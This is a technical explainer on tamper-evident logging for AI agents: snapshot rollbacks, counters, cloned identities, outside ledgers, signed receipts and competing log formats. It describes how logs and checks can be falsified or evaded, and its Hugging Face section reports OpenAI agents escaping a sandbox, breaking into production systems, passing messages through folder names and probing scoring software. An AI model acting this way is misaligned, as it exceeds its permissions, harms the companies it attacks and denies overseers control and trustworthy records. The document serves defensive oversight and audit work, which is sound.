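Agent software often saves *snapshots* so that a long job can resume after a failure. If a snapshot includes the log, restoring the agent from it also restores an old log. Wu and colleagues found that different tools save very different things. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation and the progress of the task. The coding agent Cline saves the project's files and links them to a point in the task's history. E2B, which rents out isolated machines for agents, saves all of a machine's files and memory.

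Suppose the log has 4,300 entries at 14:40, and entry 4,217 records the deletion of the table. The operator then restores a snapshot from just after entry 4,100. The recorder again has its old log head and the same signing key, and it numbers its next entry 4,101. The agent carries on, and this time entry 4,217 records a row count. The table is still missing, because the restore affected only the agent's machine.

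| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain and signatures | Accepts both histories | Each is consistent in itself |
| Timestamp tokens and beacon values | Accepts both histories | They date each history without comparing the two |
| Nonce signed with the current head | Accepts the second history | The recorder now has no other |
| Witness that last stored entry 4,080 | Accepts both histories | They are identical up to entry 4,100 |
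| Witness that last stored entry 4,260 | Detects the conflict | The second history doesn't contain the stored head |
| Outside counter raised with every entry | Detects the restore | The counter is at 4,300, but the restored log is at 4,100 |

The witness needs both the entry count and the head. When the restored recorder reports 4,101 entries, the witness can tell something is wrong because the count is lower than the stored 4,260. But if the recorder sends no report until the second history has grown past 4,260 entries, the count looks normal. The witness then has to request a consistency proof from the stored head, and the operator can't supply one.

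Timestamp tokens can help detect a rollback indirectly if the contract requires one every minute. The tokens from before 14:40 belong to the first history, so the second history has no tokens for the period between the snapshot and the restore.

All of these checks need a record that the restore doesn't affect. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* warns that a compromised data store could roll back its contents and its log together. It recommends tying the log's checkpoints to an outside witness, a replicated log or a hardware counter.

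An agent restored from a snapshot can write a different history even if nobody intends to deceive. Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a random snapshot from each run and let the agent continue. In 67.7% of the 1,735 runs, the agent acted differently in a way that could affect the task's result.

### Counters that can't go back

A *monotonic counter* is a number that anyone with access can raise but nobody can lower. To protect a log with one, the recorder takes these steps:

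1. It raises the counter, say from 4,216 to 4,217.
2. It saves the log head together with the number 4,217 and signs or encrypts them.
3. After a restart, it compares the saved number with the counter.
4. If the counter is higher, it reports a possible rollback and stops.

*Chimera* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains what goes wrong if the recorder crashes after raising the counter but before saving the log. The counter is at 4,217 but the newest saved log is numbered 4,216, so an honest recorder can't restart. Saving the log before raising the counter lets the recorder restart after a crash, but an attacker can use the gap between the two steps to restore the older state.

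*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) addresses attackers who cause such crashes on purpose. After every crash, the paper's system raises the counter by two instead of one, so a half-finished state that an attacker has prepared for the next number is useless.

Counters can also be slow, and some wear out. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, measured the counters in Intel's SGX enclaves, while Hartono, Brito and Fetzer (2024), in *CRISP*, compared several kinds. The two sets of TPM times come from different sources:

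| Counter | Time to raise | Time to read | Increases before it wears out | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | About 1.05 million | Matetic and colleagues |
| TPM | About 25 ms | About 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | Hartono and colleagues |
| TPM | About 97 ms | About 35 ms | Not given | Liu and colleagues |
| Protected area of an eMMC memory chip | 20 ms | 4 ms | 4.3 billion | Hartono and colleagues |
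| Group of four servers | 1–3 ms | About 15 ms | No limit | Hartono and colleagues |

An agent that writes one entry a second could wait 100 milliseconds each time for the counter to increase, but it would wear out an SGX counter in 12 days. If the recorder increases the counter only with each one-minute heartbeat, the counter lasts two years, but a check against it won't detect a rollback of up to a minute of entries. Hartono and colleagues make the same trade-off by increasing the counter once for several disk writes. Before doing something important, a program can wait until the counter covers its latest entries.

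Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard's battery deleted SGX counters. According to Burke and colleagues, newer systems such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV have no built-in counters, so a recorder running on them needs a TPM, another security module or an outside counter service.

Matetic and colleagues' alternative is to keep the count on a group of servers, each with its own enclave. To tolerate *f* compromised servers and *u* servers that don't respond, the group needs

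*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

servers. An update reaches at least *n* − *u* of them, and so does a later query. The two sets have at least *n* − 2*u* servers in common, which is *f* + 1, so at least one server in both sets is honest and knows the latest count. Tolerating one compromised and one unresponsive server takes four servers.

On a local network, an update took 1 to 2 milliseconds. Matetic and colleagues conclude that an attacker could defeat the system only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. An operator that owns all the machines could do that, so the client or another outsider should run some of them.

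A counter can show that the newest log is missing but can't recover it, so Chu and colleagues' system copies disk writes to backup machines. It slowed most tests by no more than 19%, but cut throughput by 71% in a mail-server test that constantly forced data onto the disk. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi and Chockler, 2025) describes a method that recovers data from other servers without hardware counters or permanent storage. The method works however many servers roll back, provided this doesn't happen too often.

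*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) relies on a program's clients to remember its history together. In its tests, a database in an enclave ran 72% to 98% as fast with this protection as without it. The program can also move to another server, which is difficult with a counter tied to one machine. If an agent had several clients, each would keep the log heads it received and compare them with the others'.

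### Copies with the same identity

Wu and colleagues point out that one E2B snapshot can start any number of machines. Each copy of the agent then has the same key, log head and next entry number. Matetic and colleagues describe an attack that sends updates to one copy of a program and queries to another. The operator in the database dispute could likewise send the deletion to one copy and the auditor's questions to the other. The second copy would pass a nonce check because it would return its own latest log head.

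A shared counter helps detect copies of a recorder if it accepts an increase only when the request includes the current value. Counters inside each machine don't help, because every copy can raise its own. Suppose two copies start after entry 4,100. The first raises the shared counter to 4,101. The second's request still gives 4,100 as the current value, so the counter service rejects it. A witness would also detect the copies, because it would receive two different heads for 4,101 entries under the same identity.

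A design that protects against rollback may not protect against copying. Liu and colleagues, for instance, treat copying as a separate attack that their design doesn't address, though they mention that a TPM can help prevent it.

Running several copies is often legitimate, for example when an operator wants an agent to try three solutions at once. Each copy should get its own key and identity, and its first entry should record the snapshot and log head it started from. The witness needs a list of these identities, and it should reject entries from any copy that still uses the original identity. The operator could still hide a copy that never contacts the witness.

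### Logging a legitimate restore

A restore after a crash can be technically identical to one that hides a deletion. A verifier can tell them apart by checking whether the log records the restore. Burke and colleagues built a system on this principle, mainly for software releases. When an authorised user restores an old version, the system records a new step with a reference to that version, the reason and, optionally, the user's identity. A dishonest administrator can still order a restore but can't conceal it. In tests with the GitLab software platform, the system added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the duration of complex ones.

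An agent's operator can do the same by keeping the log outside the snapshot. In the example, the log continues after entry 4,300:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 4,217 | Table deleted |
| 4,300 | Last entry before the restore |
| 4,301 | Agent restored to its state after entry 4,100, with the reason, the person responsible and a new branch identifier |
| 4,302 | First action after the restore |
| 4,418 | Row count, which would have been the second entry 4,217 |

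The original deletion stays in the log, and no two entries have the same number. Receipts should include the branch identifier so that an approval given before the restore doesn't match an action taken after it.

An action may also be in progress when the agent crashes. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 tasks with lasting outside effects, such as payments and messages, after the agent acted but before the result was saved. After the restore, the agent repeated the action in 90 cases. When they instead saved each task as completed before carrying it out, the agent wrongly skipped the action in 93 cases. If the log has separate entries for calls and results, an interrupted call appears as a call without a result. The restored agent should then check with the bank or query the database to find out what happened before it tries again.

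Zheng and colleagues propose placing a program between the agent and its tools to record every irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares each new request with the recorded ones. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the program returns the old result without repeating the action. If it differs, for instance in the recipient of a payment, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch. Zheng and colleagues have demonstrated the attacks but have not yet built this defence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could fool it.

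There has been little other work on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

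## Checking the log against records the agent did not write

Hashes, timestamps and counters protect an entry only after the recorder writes it. If the entry was false when written, they preserve the false statement and give it a reliable date. If the recorder leaves an event out, the remaining entries still link together without a gap.

Logs can omit events by accident. In February 2026, a customer reported events missing from the audit logs for OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. According to OpenAI (2026), its engineers had moved some functions to a new service without setting a variable that the service needed to publish those logs. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events.

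Some recorders miss certain kinds of event entirely. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or a tool in ten test scenarios. But its average completeness was 0.652 out of 1 when measured against all the kinds of evidence the scenarios should have produced.

To detect a false or missing entry, a verifier needs a second record of the same events, made by someone else.

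### Intact logs with false contents

Dai and colleagues looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and found none in the sixteen agent frameworks they studied. Three frameworks keep an append-only log, but the harness writes it, and in one of them the harness also computes the log's checksum. The other thirteen keep no comparable record. A language model rated the frameworks from their source code, and a model from another company gave the same rating to fifteen of them and partial credit to the other.

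The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and made the tool write false logs. In 14 runs the tool left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check.

They also found real omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects them all and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor might still want to know that an agent had tried, for example, to delete a table. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

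### What readers notice

A careful reader might hope to spot a false log from its contents. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and made a copy of each with one item removed, changed or invented. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Other readers then judged one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
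|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The researchers consider Claude Sonnet 5 the best reader, because Gemini caught more alterations only by also rejecting two in five genuine logs.

Missing replies were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the faithful logs than of the incomplete ones. Invented sentences were easier to notice, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught all 14.

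The models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a run, naming the fault in 74% to 91% of cases. They also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's own words. A confident and correct-sounding account from an AI reader is therefore weak evidence that the log is complete.

### A ledger outside the harness

The study's remedy is a second log, the *ledger*, written by programs that the harness does not control. One program records every message between the harness and the model, and another records every process that starts and every file that changes. The ledger has its own hash chain, and a public service timestamps its newest row.

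A simple program then compares the ledger with the harness's log. An item that appears only in the ledger is an omission. An item that appears only in the harness's log is an invention or alteration, unless it belongs to a short list of text that the harness is allowed to add.

| Test | False or altered logs detected | False alarms on unaltered logs |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately false logs from aider | 28 of 28 | Not part of this test |
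| New runs with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with exemptions added later |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing because the researchers could not adjust the rules to fit the logs. The comparison reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but these weren't false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped those calls.

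False log entries are harder to detect when the harness gives the model the same false information. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues used a program to change any failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The ledger's copy of the model traffic therefore contained the false results too. But the ledger also held the exit code of each test process, a number that shows whether the process succeeded. The exit codes exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

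The researchers also gave a model the checking rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded. A stricter version of the rules, which lets each ledger item support only one log item, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

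The checks can't detect a change to the text of a run's last tool result. The harness doesn't send that result back to the model, so the ledger has only its exit code. The checks also don't cover prompts that the harness writes. The study is fairly small, with five harnesses, fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each and one operator. The alterations it describes involve messages, test results and filenames, not times.

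### Who keeps the ledger

Dai and colleagues treat the harness as the adversary and assume the operator is honest. In the database dispute, the operator would probably run both the harness and the ledger, and could rewrite their records to match.

The company that provides the model may have a copy of the traffic that the operator can't change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs. These copies matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same results on both. A client could ask for the same comparison, but the provider's copies don't show which processes ran on the operator's machine. An operator that runs an open model on its own hardware has no outside provider, so the client, or a company that both sides accept, would have to host the ledger.

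### Dating the deletion itself

The beacon value and timestamp token in the agent's log showed that the recorder wrote entry 4,217 between 14:36:00 and 14:37:06. The operator can still argue, without contradicting the log's dates, that the agent deleted the table at 14:32:07 and the recorder wrote the entry four minutes late, perhaps because of a backlog.

To date the deletion, the evidence has to involve the database server, where the deletion happened. Suppose an independent hosting company runs that server. A fresh value in the request can then show the earliest possible time:

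1. The harness puts the newest drand value in the deletion request.
2. The server carries out the request and keeps a copy that includes the value.

The harness could not have sent this request before drand published the value, so the deletion came later.

The server's reply can show the latest possible time:

1. After deleting the table, the server generates a long random confirmation number and returns it.
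2. The recorder puts the number in an entry and gets a timestamp token that covers it.
3. The verifier asks the hosting company to confirm that the number belongs to this deletion.

The recorder could not have known the number until the deletion was complete, so the deletion came before the time in the token. This inference fails if the operator can guess the number, for instance because the server issues numbers in sequence. It also fails if the server issues the number when it accepts the request and deletes the table later. The number must also belong to the right table, or the operator could delete an unimportant table at 14:32 and use that confirmation.

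With both pieces of evidence, the time of the deletion satisfies

*E*<sub>request</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>deletion</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>reply</sub>

where *E*<sub>request</sub> is the time of the value in the request and *L*<sub>reply</sub> is the latest bound for the entry containing the confirmation number. The result depends on what evidence exists:

| Value in the request | Latest bound for the confirmation number | Did the deletion come before 14:35:00? |
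|---|---|---|
| 14:32:03 | 14:33:02 | Yes |
| 14:35:30 | 14:37:06 | No |
| 14:32:03 | 14:37:06 | Undetermined |
| None | 14:37:06 | Undetermined |

If entry 4,217 contains a confirmation number but the request contained no fresh value, the last row applies. An honest operator with a slow recorder may still have other evidence. A harness usually passes a tool's result back to the model, so the confirmation number may also appear in the next model call. If the model provider kept a copy of that call with the number in it and recorded its arrival at 14:32:15, the deletion had happened by then.

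### Receipts from the receiving service

The hosting company could also sign a statement about the deletion when it happens. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol for this called Sello:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an access token. The token contains an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, the person or company it works for.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the request.
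3. It creates a receipt with hashes of the request and the result, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it.
5. It publishes the signed receipt in a transparency log.

The operator doesn't have the service's signing key, so it can't forge or change a receipt. In Figuera's tests, the service needed about 0.45 milliseconds of computation to create a receipt, and the owner needed about 0.28 milliseconds to check one. These times exclude sending the receipt to a public log. A signed receipt is 467 bytes.

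In the database dispute, the receipt could date the deletion without relying on the recorder. The receipt contains a hash of the request, including any drand value in it. If the request contained the 14:32:03 value and the log added the receipt at 14:32:20, the deletion happened between those times. However, the service can publish receipts in the background, and a delay in publishing makes the latest possible time less precise.

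The service also writes its own time in the receipt, but someone who steals the service's key could put any time there. Figuera therefore uses the time the log added the receipt to decide whether the receipt predates the key's revocation. A forged receipt still passes if the thief gets it into the log before the service revokes the key. The rule needs a log with a trustworthy clock. Figuera's reference log is Rekor, whose second version would need a timestamp authority alongside it.

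Only the owner can decrypt a receipt, so an operator that acted properly might be unable to use it to defend itself. If the client is the owner, the operator would need the client's cooperation or a separate copy from the hosting company.

An agent leaves no receipt if it acts without calling a participating service, for example by deleting a file on its own machine. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and doesn't solve it. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, although receipts from other services involved in the same job may contradict it. A dishonest log could return only ten of an agent's twenty receipts, each with a valid proof. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having services publish each receipt in several logs.

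The largest obstacle is lack of adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services have no reason to issue receipts. A legal requirement could change that, as could payment systems that pay only services that issue receipts.

### Recorders in attested hardware

An operator can make its own recorder more trustworthy by running it in a secure enclave or a confidential virtual machine. The recorder can create its signing key inside the protected memory, where the operator can't copy it. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's review of related work, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* uses this kind of hardware and issues a provenance token for each action.

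Attestation shows which program is running, but not that it keeps a complete log. An unmodified copy of SWE-agent would pass attestation and still omit the replies it refused from its log.

The recorder also misses anything that doesn't pass through it. If the agent has a second network connection and knows the database password, it can delete the table without going through the recorder. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was the program that logged its traffic. No connection bypassed that exit in any of the 84 runs. Keeping the database password inside the recorder would give similar protection.

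The operator controls what is outside the protected memory and could connect the recorder to a fake database server that replies "table deleted". The recorder would log that reply as received. To prevent this, the recorder should check the server's certificate, and the verifier should know in advance which server the recorder was supposed to reach.

### Putting events from several logs in order

When several agents work together, each may have its own log and clock. Suppose a cleanup agent has to wait for a backup agent to copy a table before it deletes the original. The cleanup agent's clock is four minutes slow:

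| True time | Time in the log | Counter | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:35:40 | 14:35:40 | 50 | Backup agent finishes the copy |
| 14:35:44 | 14:35:44 | 51 | Backup agent sends a message with its log head, 7d21 |
| 14:35:45 | 14:31:45 | 52 | Cleanup agent receives the message and logs 7d21 |
| 14:36:20 | 14:32:20 | 53 | Cleanup agent deletes the original |

If the events are sorted by the times in the logs, the deletion comes 3 minutes 20 seconds before the copy finishes. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the cleanup agent had destroyed the only copy of the table.

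In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order such events without relying on clocks. One event *happened before* another in any of these cases:

- Both belong to the same agent, and the first comes earlier in its sequence.
- The first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt.
- A series of such steps leads from the first to the second.

The copy came before the message was sent, the message was sent before it arrived, and it arrived before the deletion, so the copy came before the deletion. If no such series of steps connects two events in either direction, Lamport calls them *concurrent*, which means only that this method can't order them.

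The counter column shows Lamport's logical clock. Each agent adds one for every event, and when it receives a message with a higher number, it first raises its own counter to that number. Later events in a series always have higher numbers, but a higher number alone doesn't prove that an event came later. A dishonest agent can also write any number.

A hash is stronger evidence. The backup agent's log head, 7d21, depends on the entry for the finished copy, so nobody could have known it before that entry existed. The cleanup agent's log contains 7d21 before the entry for the deletion. The deletion entry is therefore newer than the backup entry, whatever the clocks showed.

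Agents may not exchange messages at useful moments. In 2002, Maniatis and Baker, in *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*, proposed regular exchanges between services that don't trust one another. Applied to two agents' logs, A and B, an exchange works like this:

1. A sends B its signed log head, with proof that it continues the last head B received.
2. B checks the proof, stores A's head and includes it in the calculation of its own next head.
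3. B sends back proof that it has done so.

Everything A logged before sending its head is now provably older than B's new head and everything after it. B also sends its heads to A, so A can place B's entries on its own timeline. If B included A's tenth head before writing an entry, and A included B's next head in its own fourteenth, the entry falls between A's tenth and fourteenth heads. A can work this out without trusting B's clock, and the proof remains usable if B shuts down. Exchanging heads more often narrows the interval.

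Maniatis and Baker estimated that their prototype could connect a few hundred services using 2% to 8% of the computing capacity of an ordinary PC of the time. Each participant sends its head to every other participant, so 300 of them would send 89,700 messages each round. For the handful of agents in a typical job, the load is small.

B could still equivocate, exchanging one version of its log with A and another with a third party, C. Maniatis and Baker point out that this can't change the order of events between honest participants. But if an event appears only in the version B exchanged with A, C can't place it in time.

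If two agents never exchanged hashes, a verifier has to use the outside time limits for each log. The order of two entries is certain only if the interval for one ends before the interval for the other begins.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how much investigators can recover from incomplete records. They had three main sources:

| Record | Contents | Main gaps |
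|---|---|---|
| Logs from an outside code sandbox that the agents used | About 17,600 actions | Actions that Hugging Face could not recover |
| Transcripts from OpenAI | Actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents | Some activity, and the times of individual actions |
| Copy of the agents' main message board | More than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent elsewhere, and possibly later edits |

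Hugging Face worked from the sandbox logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count of 17,600 actions includes only those that Hugging Face was "able to recover", so the true total is unknown.

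METR checked the transcripts against a message board that the agents had improvised in a store for software packages, where they left messages in folder names. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' containers reset, which wiped recent activity from the transcripts.

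With a sample of 100, these estimates could be off by several percentage points. The method also can't find activity that is missing from both records. Agents sometimes communicated through other services, though METR thinks this accounted for a small minority of their messages.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the package store. METR found no successful edits or deletions, but couldn't rule them out because it had no transcripts from those last days. If someone had anchored a hash of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the earlier messages after that date.

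The order of some events was uncertain because times were missing from the transcripts. METR had exact times for only 20 tool calls, which it used to check its estimates for the rest. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board. The investigators suspect that its date or position was wrong, or that it wasn't tampering.

OpenAI reports that, from 8 July, agents used a vulnerability to reach the internet. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part, but could not explain why many of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

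The two investigations also reached different conclusions about the agents' aim. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked.

Both used AI models to read the records because there was too much material for people to read in the time available. METR warns that its AI readers often showed poor judgement and probably made mistakes that nobody caught. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

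## How agent log formats and regulations treat time

An operator can date its agent's log with outside timestamps and beacon values, but it will probably do so only if a log format, a contract or a law requires it. Several groups proposed formats for agents' logs in 2026, and four of them differ widely in how they handle time:

- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, defines a hash-chained log in JSON, with an optional field for a token from a timestamp authority (TSA).
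- Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, applies the SCITT architecture for transparency logs to agents. The operator signs each record and sends it to an independent *custodian*, who returns a signed receipt.
- *TRACE v0.1* (2026) defines a signed record of which model, policy and tools an agent used while running in protected hardware.
- halo-record is the open-source logging package whose witness can expose deleted entries. According to Help Net Security, Brian Kuan wrote it, and it runs inside the agent.

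### What standing the formats have

None of the four is an official standard. Sharif's and Emirdag's documents are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months. The label "Standards Track" on the first page of Sharif's draft shows the status he hopes it will get. Emirdag's draft dates from April 2026 and expires on 15 October.

Three other proposals compete with them. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines another signed format that works with SCITT services. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes signed receipts for decisions about which tools an agent may use. The 1F916 Protocol Project (2026) has its own draft and argues that no deployed standard lets an outsider check an agent's history without trusting its operator or platform.

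TRACE has more backing. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that the company OPAQUE had contributed the specification, which OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The foundation will provide neutral governance, and the Coalition for Secure AI will host the technical work. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this isn't a count of users because automated systems often download the same package many times. The version published in June was a developer preview that could still change in incompatible ways.

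Many of the people behind these formats have a commercial interest in them. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, and AMD and Intel sell the processors that TRACE relies on. Sharif lists the company CyberSecAI as his affiliation. Emirdag's record format comes from the *Evidence Envelope Specification* (2026), which the company VERIDIC published, and he writes in his draft that demand for custody of such records comes mainly from lenders and insurers. Kuan plans to fund halo-record by running a witness service. These interests don't make the designs wrong, but so far most of the claims about the designs come from the people who created them.

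### The formats compared

| | Agent Audit Trail | SCITT profile | TRACE | halo-record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the time | The agent or a separate recorder | The operator's recorder; the custodian adds the time of admission | The recorder in protected hardware | Presumably the operator's systems |
| Latest bound | Optional, from a TSA token | Required, from the custodian's receipt | Only if the public registry's dates are trustworthy | Only if an outside witness dates the log heads |
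| Earliest bound | Only as a side effect of TSA tokens | None | None in the published sample | None |
| How an outdated or shortened log is caught | Closing record and outside copy of its hash, both recommended | The custodian holds the full sequence | Signed call count and log head | Optional witness |
| Who can verify | Anyone with the log | Anyone with the record, the previous hash or a receipt, and the operator's public key | Anyone who trusts the hardware maker | Anyone with the log |

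Of the four, only the SCITT profile clearly requires outside evidence of the latest time an entry could have been written. None requires a random beacon or a challenge from the verifier, so none reliably shows the earliest time an entry could have been written.

### Optional protections in the Agent Audit Trail

Sharif forbids backdating, but the main check a verifier can make is that no entry has an earlier time than the one before it. In the database dispute, entry 4,216 has the time 14:31:50, so entry 4,217 passes this check with a false time of 14:32:07.

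The format has five *trust levels*, from L0, where the agent has no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both sides continuously check each other's identity. The agent may write its own log at L0 and L1. Sharif recommends having a separate component write the log from L2 upwards and using TSA tokens from L3 upwards. Because these are only recommendations, an operator can claim L4 without following either.

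Each record can also contain a nonce, which is meant to expose repeated records. Unlike a verifier's challenge, the nonce doesn't have to come from outside, so a recorder that generates its own nonces can write an entry at any time.

Because the format stores the TSA token inside the record, the token also shows that this record and every later one were completed no earlier than the token's time. Sharif doesn't specify which hash the TSA should sign. It can't be the hash of the finished record, because that hash covers the token, but two programs could still choose different hashes and reject each other's records.

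The draft also requires each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk AI systems, a record must come before any action that changes an outside system, such as a deletion. Without a TSA token from before the action, the label is only the recorder's claim, and it can easily be wrong. In Sharif's own example, a record labelled as written before a call contains the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which the recorder could not have known until the call ended.

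In the same example, a payment record labelled as written afterwards has the time 14:00:00.320 and a duration of 890 milliseconds. The session closes at 14:00:01.210, exactly 890 milliseconds later, so the recorded time is apparently when the payment started. Another recorder could reasonably use the time the payment finished.

To catch a shortened log, Sharif recommends ending each session with a closing record that contains a hash covering the earlier records, and storing a copy of the hash in a separate append-only system. If an agent stops without writing a closing record, a monitoring program should detect this and add one. An operator that cuts off the end of a log could also add a closing record, so the client needs the copy outside the operator's control to detect the cut.

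Erased records are another weak point. An operator that has to delete personal data replaces the record with a *tombstone*, which keeps the original time and hash. The next record no longer matches the tombstone's contents, so the verifier compares it with the stored hash instead. That hash doesn't cover the tombstone itself, so a dishonest operator could change the tombstone's time without breaking the chain, provided the times stayed in order. A verifier should therefore treat a tombstone's time as unprotected unless an outside party kept the original.

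### The custodian's receipt and the 300-second rule

Emirdag's records contain separate times for when the action finished and when the recorder captured it. The custodian's receipt adds the time of admission. The custodian must reject a record unless it meets these conditions, among others:

- The action time is no later than the capture time.
- The capture time is within 300 seconds of submission.
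- The record contains the previous record's hash and has the next number in the sequence.

Like a TSA token, the receipt gives the latest possible time at which the entry was created. That time depends on the custodian's clock, and the draft does not specify how accurate the clock must be.

The 300-second rule limits only the capture time. At 14:38:00, a recorder can no longer submit an entry with a capture time of 14:32:07, because 353 seconds have passed. But it can write 14:37:50 as the capture time and keep 14:32:07 as the action time. The action time could even be a year old, as long as the capture time is recent.

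The record format also has a field for the time of admission, which is empty until the custodian accepts the record. The operator has already signed the record by then, so filling in the field would invalidate the signature. A verifier should rely on the time in the receipt instead.

The numbering makes it hard to remove or insert entries. If the operator hands over entries 4,216 and 4,218, the missing number is obvious, but if the log stops at 4,216, the verifier has to ask the custodian for the newest number. Emirdag also argues that a gap would reveal suppressed records even if an intruder controlled the recorder. That is true only if the recorder had already assigned the numbers, because an intruder who discards an action before it gets a number leaves no gap.

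The client still has to trust the custodian. Emirdag assumes that the custodian is honest and has no financial interest in the agent's behaviour, although the operator may well be paying for the service. He acknowledges that if the custodian and operator collude, they can invent or suppress records, and someone who sees only that custodian's receipts will not notice. The independent witnesses that other transparency logs use would make this harder.

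### One record per session in TRACE

TRACE relies mainly on attestation, which lets the client check which program produced the record. Its reference software, described in *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, signs the record with a key that never leaves the protected hardware. However, the record's time is only as reliable as the clock the protected program reads.

By default, the software signs one record per session. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it adds each tool call to a protected hash chain as it happens, then signs a record covering those entries. An operator can configure it to sign a record for every call instead. If a session lasts from 09:00 to 18:00 and its only signed record dates from 18:00, that record can't show whether entry 4,217 existed before 14:35.

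The signed record includes the number of tool calls and the first and last hashes of the log. Someone who holds the record can detect a log with fewer calls than that number. The operator could still withhold the whole record, or present one from an earlier session as the latest. A public registry of TRACE records can help the client detect this, but the client has to know which records to expect.

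The published sample has no nonce, although TRACE builds on the EAT token format, which has a field for one. The sample also shows why a verifier should compare all the times in a record. Its issue time, given in seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, while its registry link contains the date 23 June 2026. These are placeholder values, but a one-year difference in a real record would need an explanation.

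### Entry 4,217 in the strictest and loosest formats

The SCITT profile has the strictest rules on time because it requires an outside receipt for every record. The loosest rules are those of halo-record when it is used without an outside witness. According to halo-record's documentation, an operator can delete a bad day's entries from the log and rebuild the hash chain.

The package can send the number of records and the latest hash to a witness, but this is optional, and the witness can be a file on the operator's own computer. Kuan points out that a witness convinces a customer only if the customer has reason to trust it.

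Suppose the agent deleted the database table at 14:36:18 and the recorder logged the deletion at 14:36:20. The comparison table shows whether each arrangement detects three ways of backdating the deletion to 14:32:07. The outside witness receives the log head every hour, on the hour.

| Backdating | halo-record alone | halo-record with an outside witness | SCITT profile with an honest custodian |
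|---|---|---|---|
| The recorder writes the false time at 14:36:20 | No | No | No |
| The operator changes the time at 14:50 | No | No | Yes |
| The operator changes the time a week later | No | Yes | Yes |

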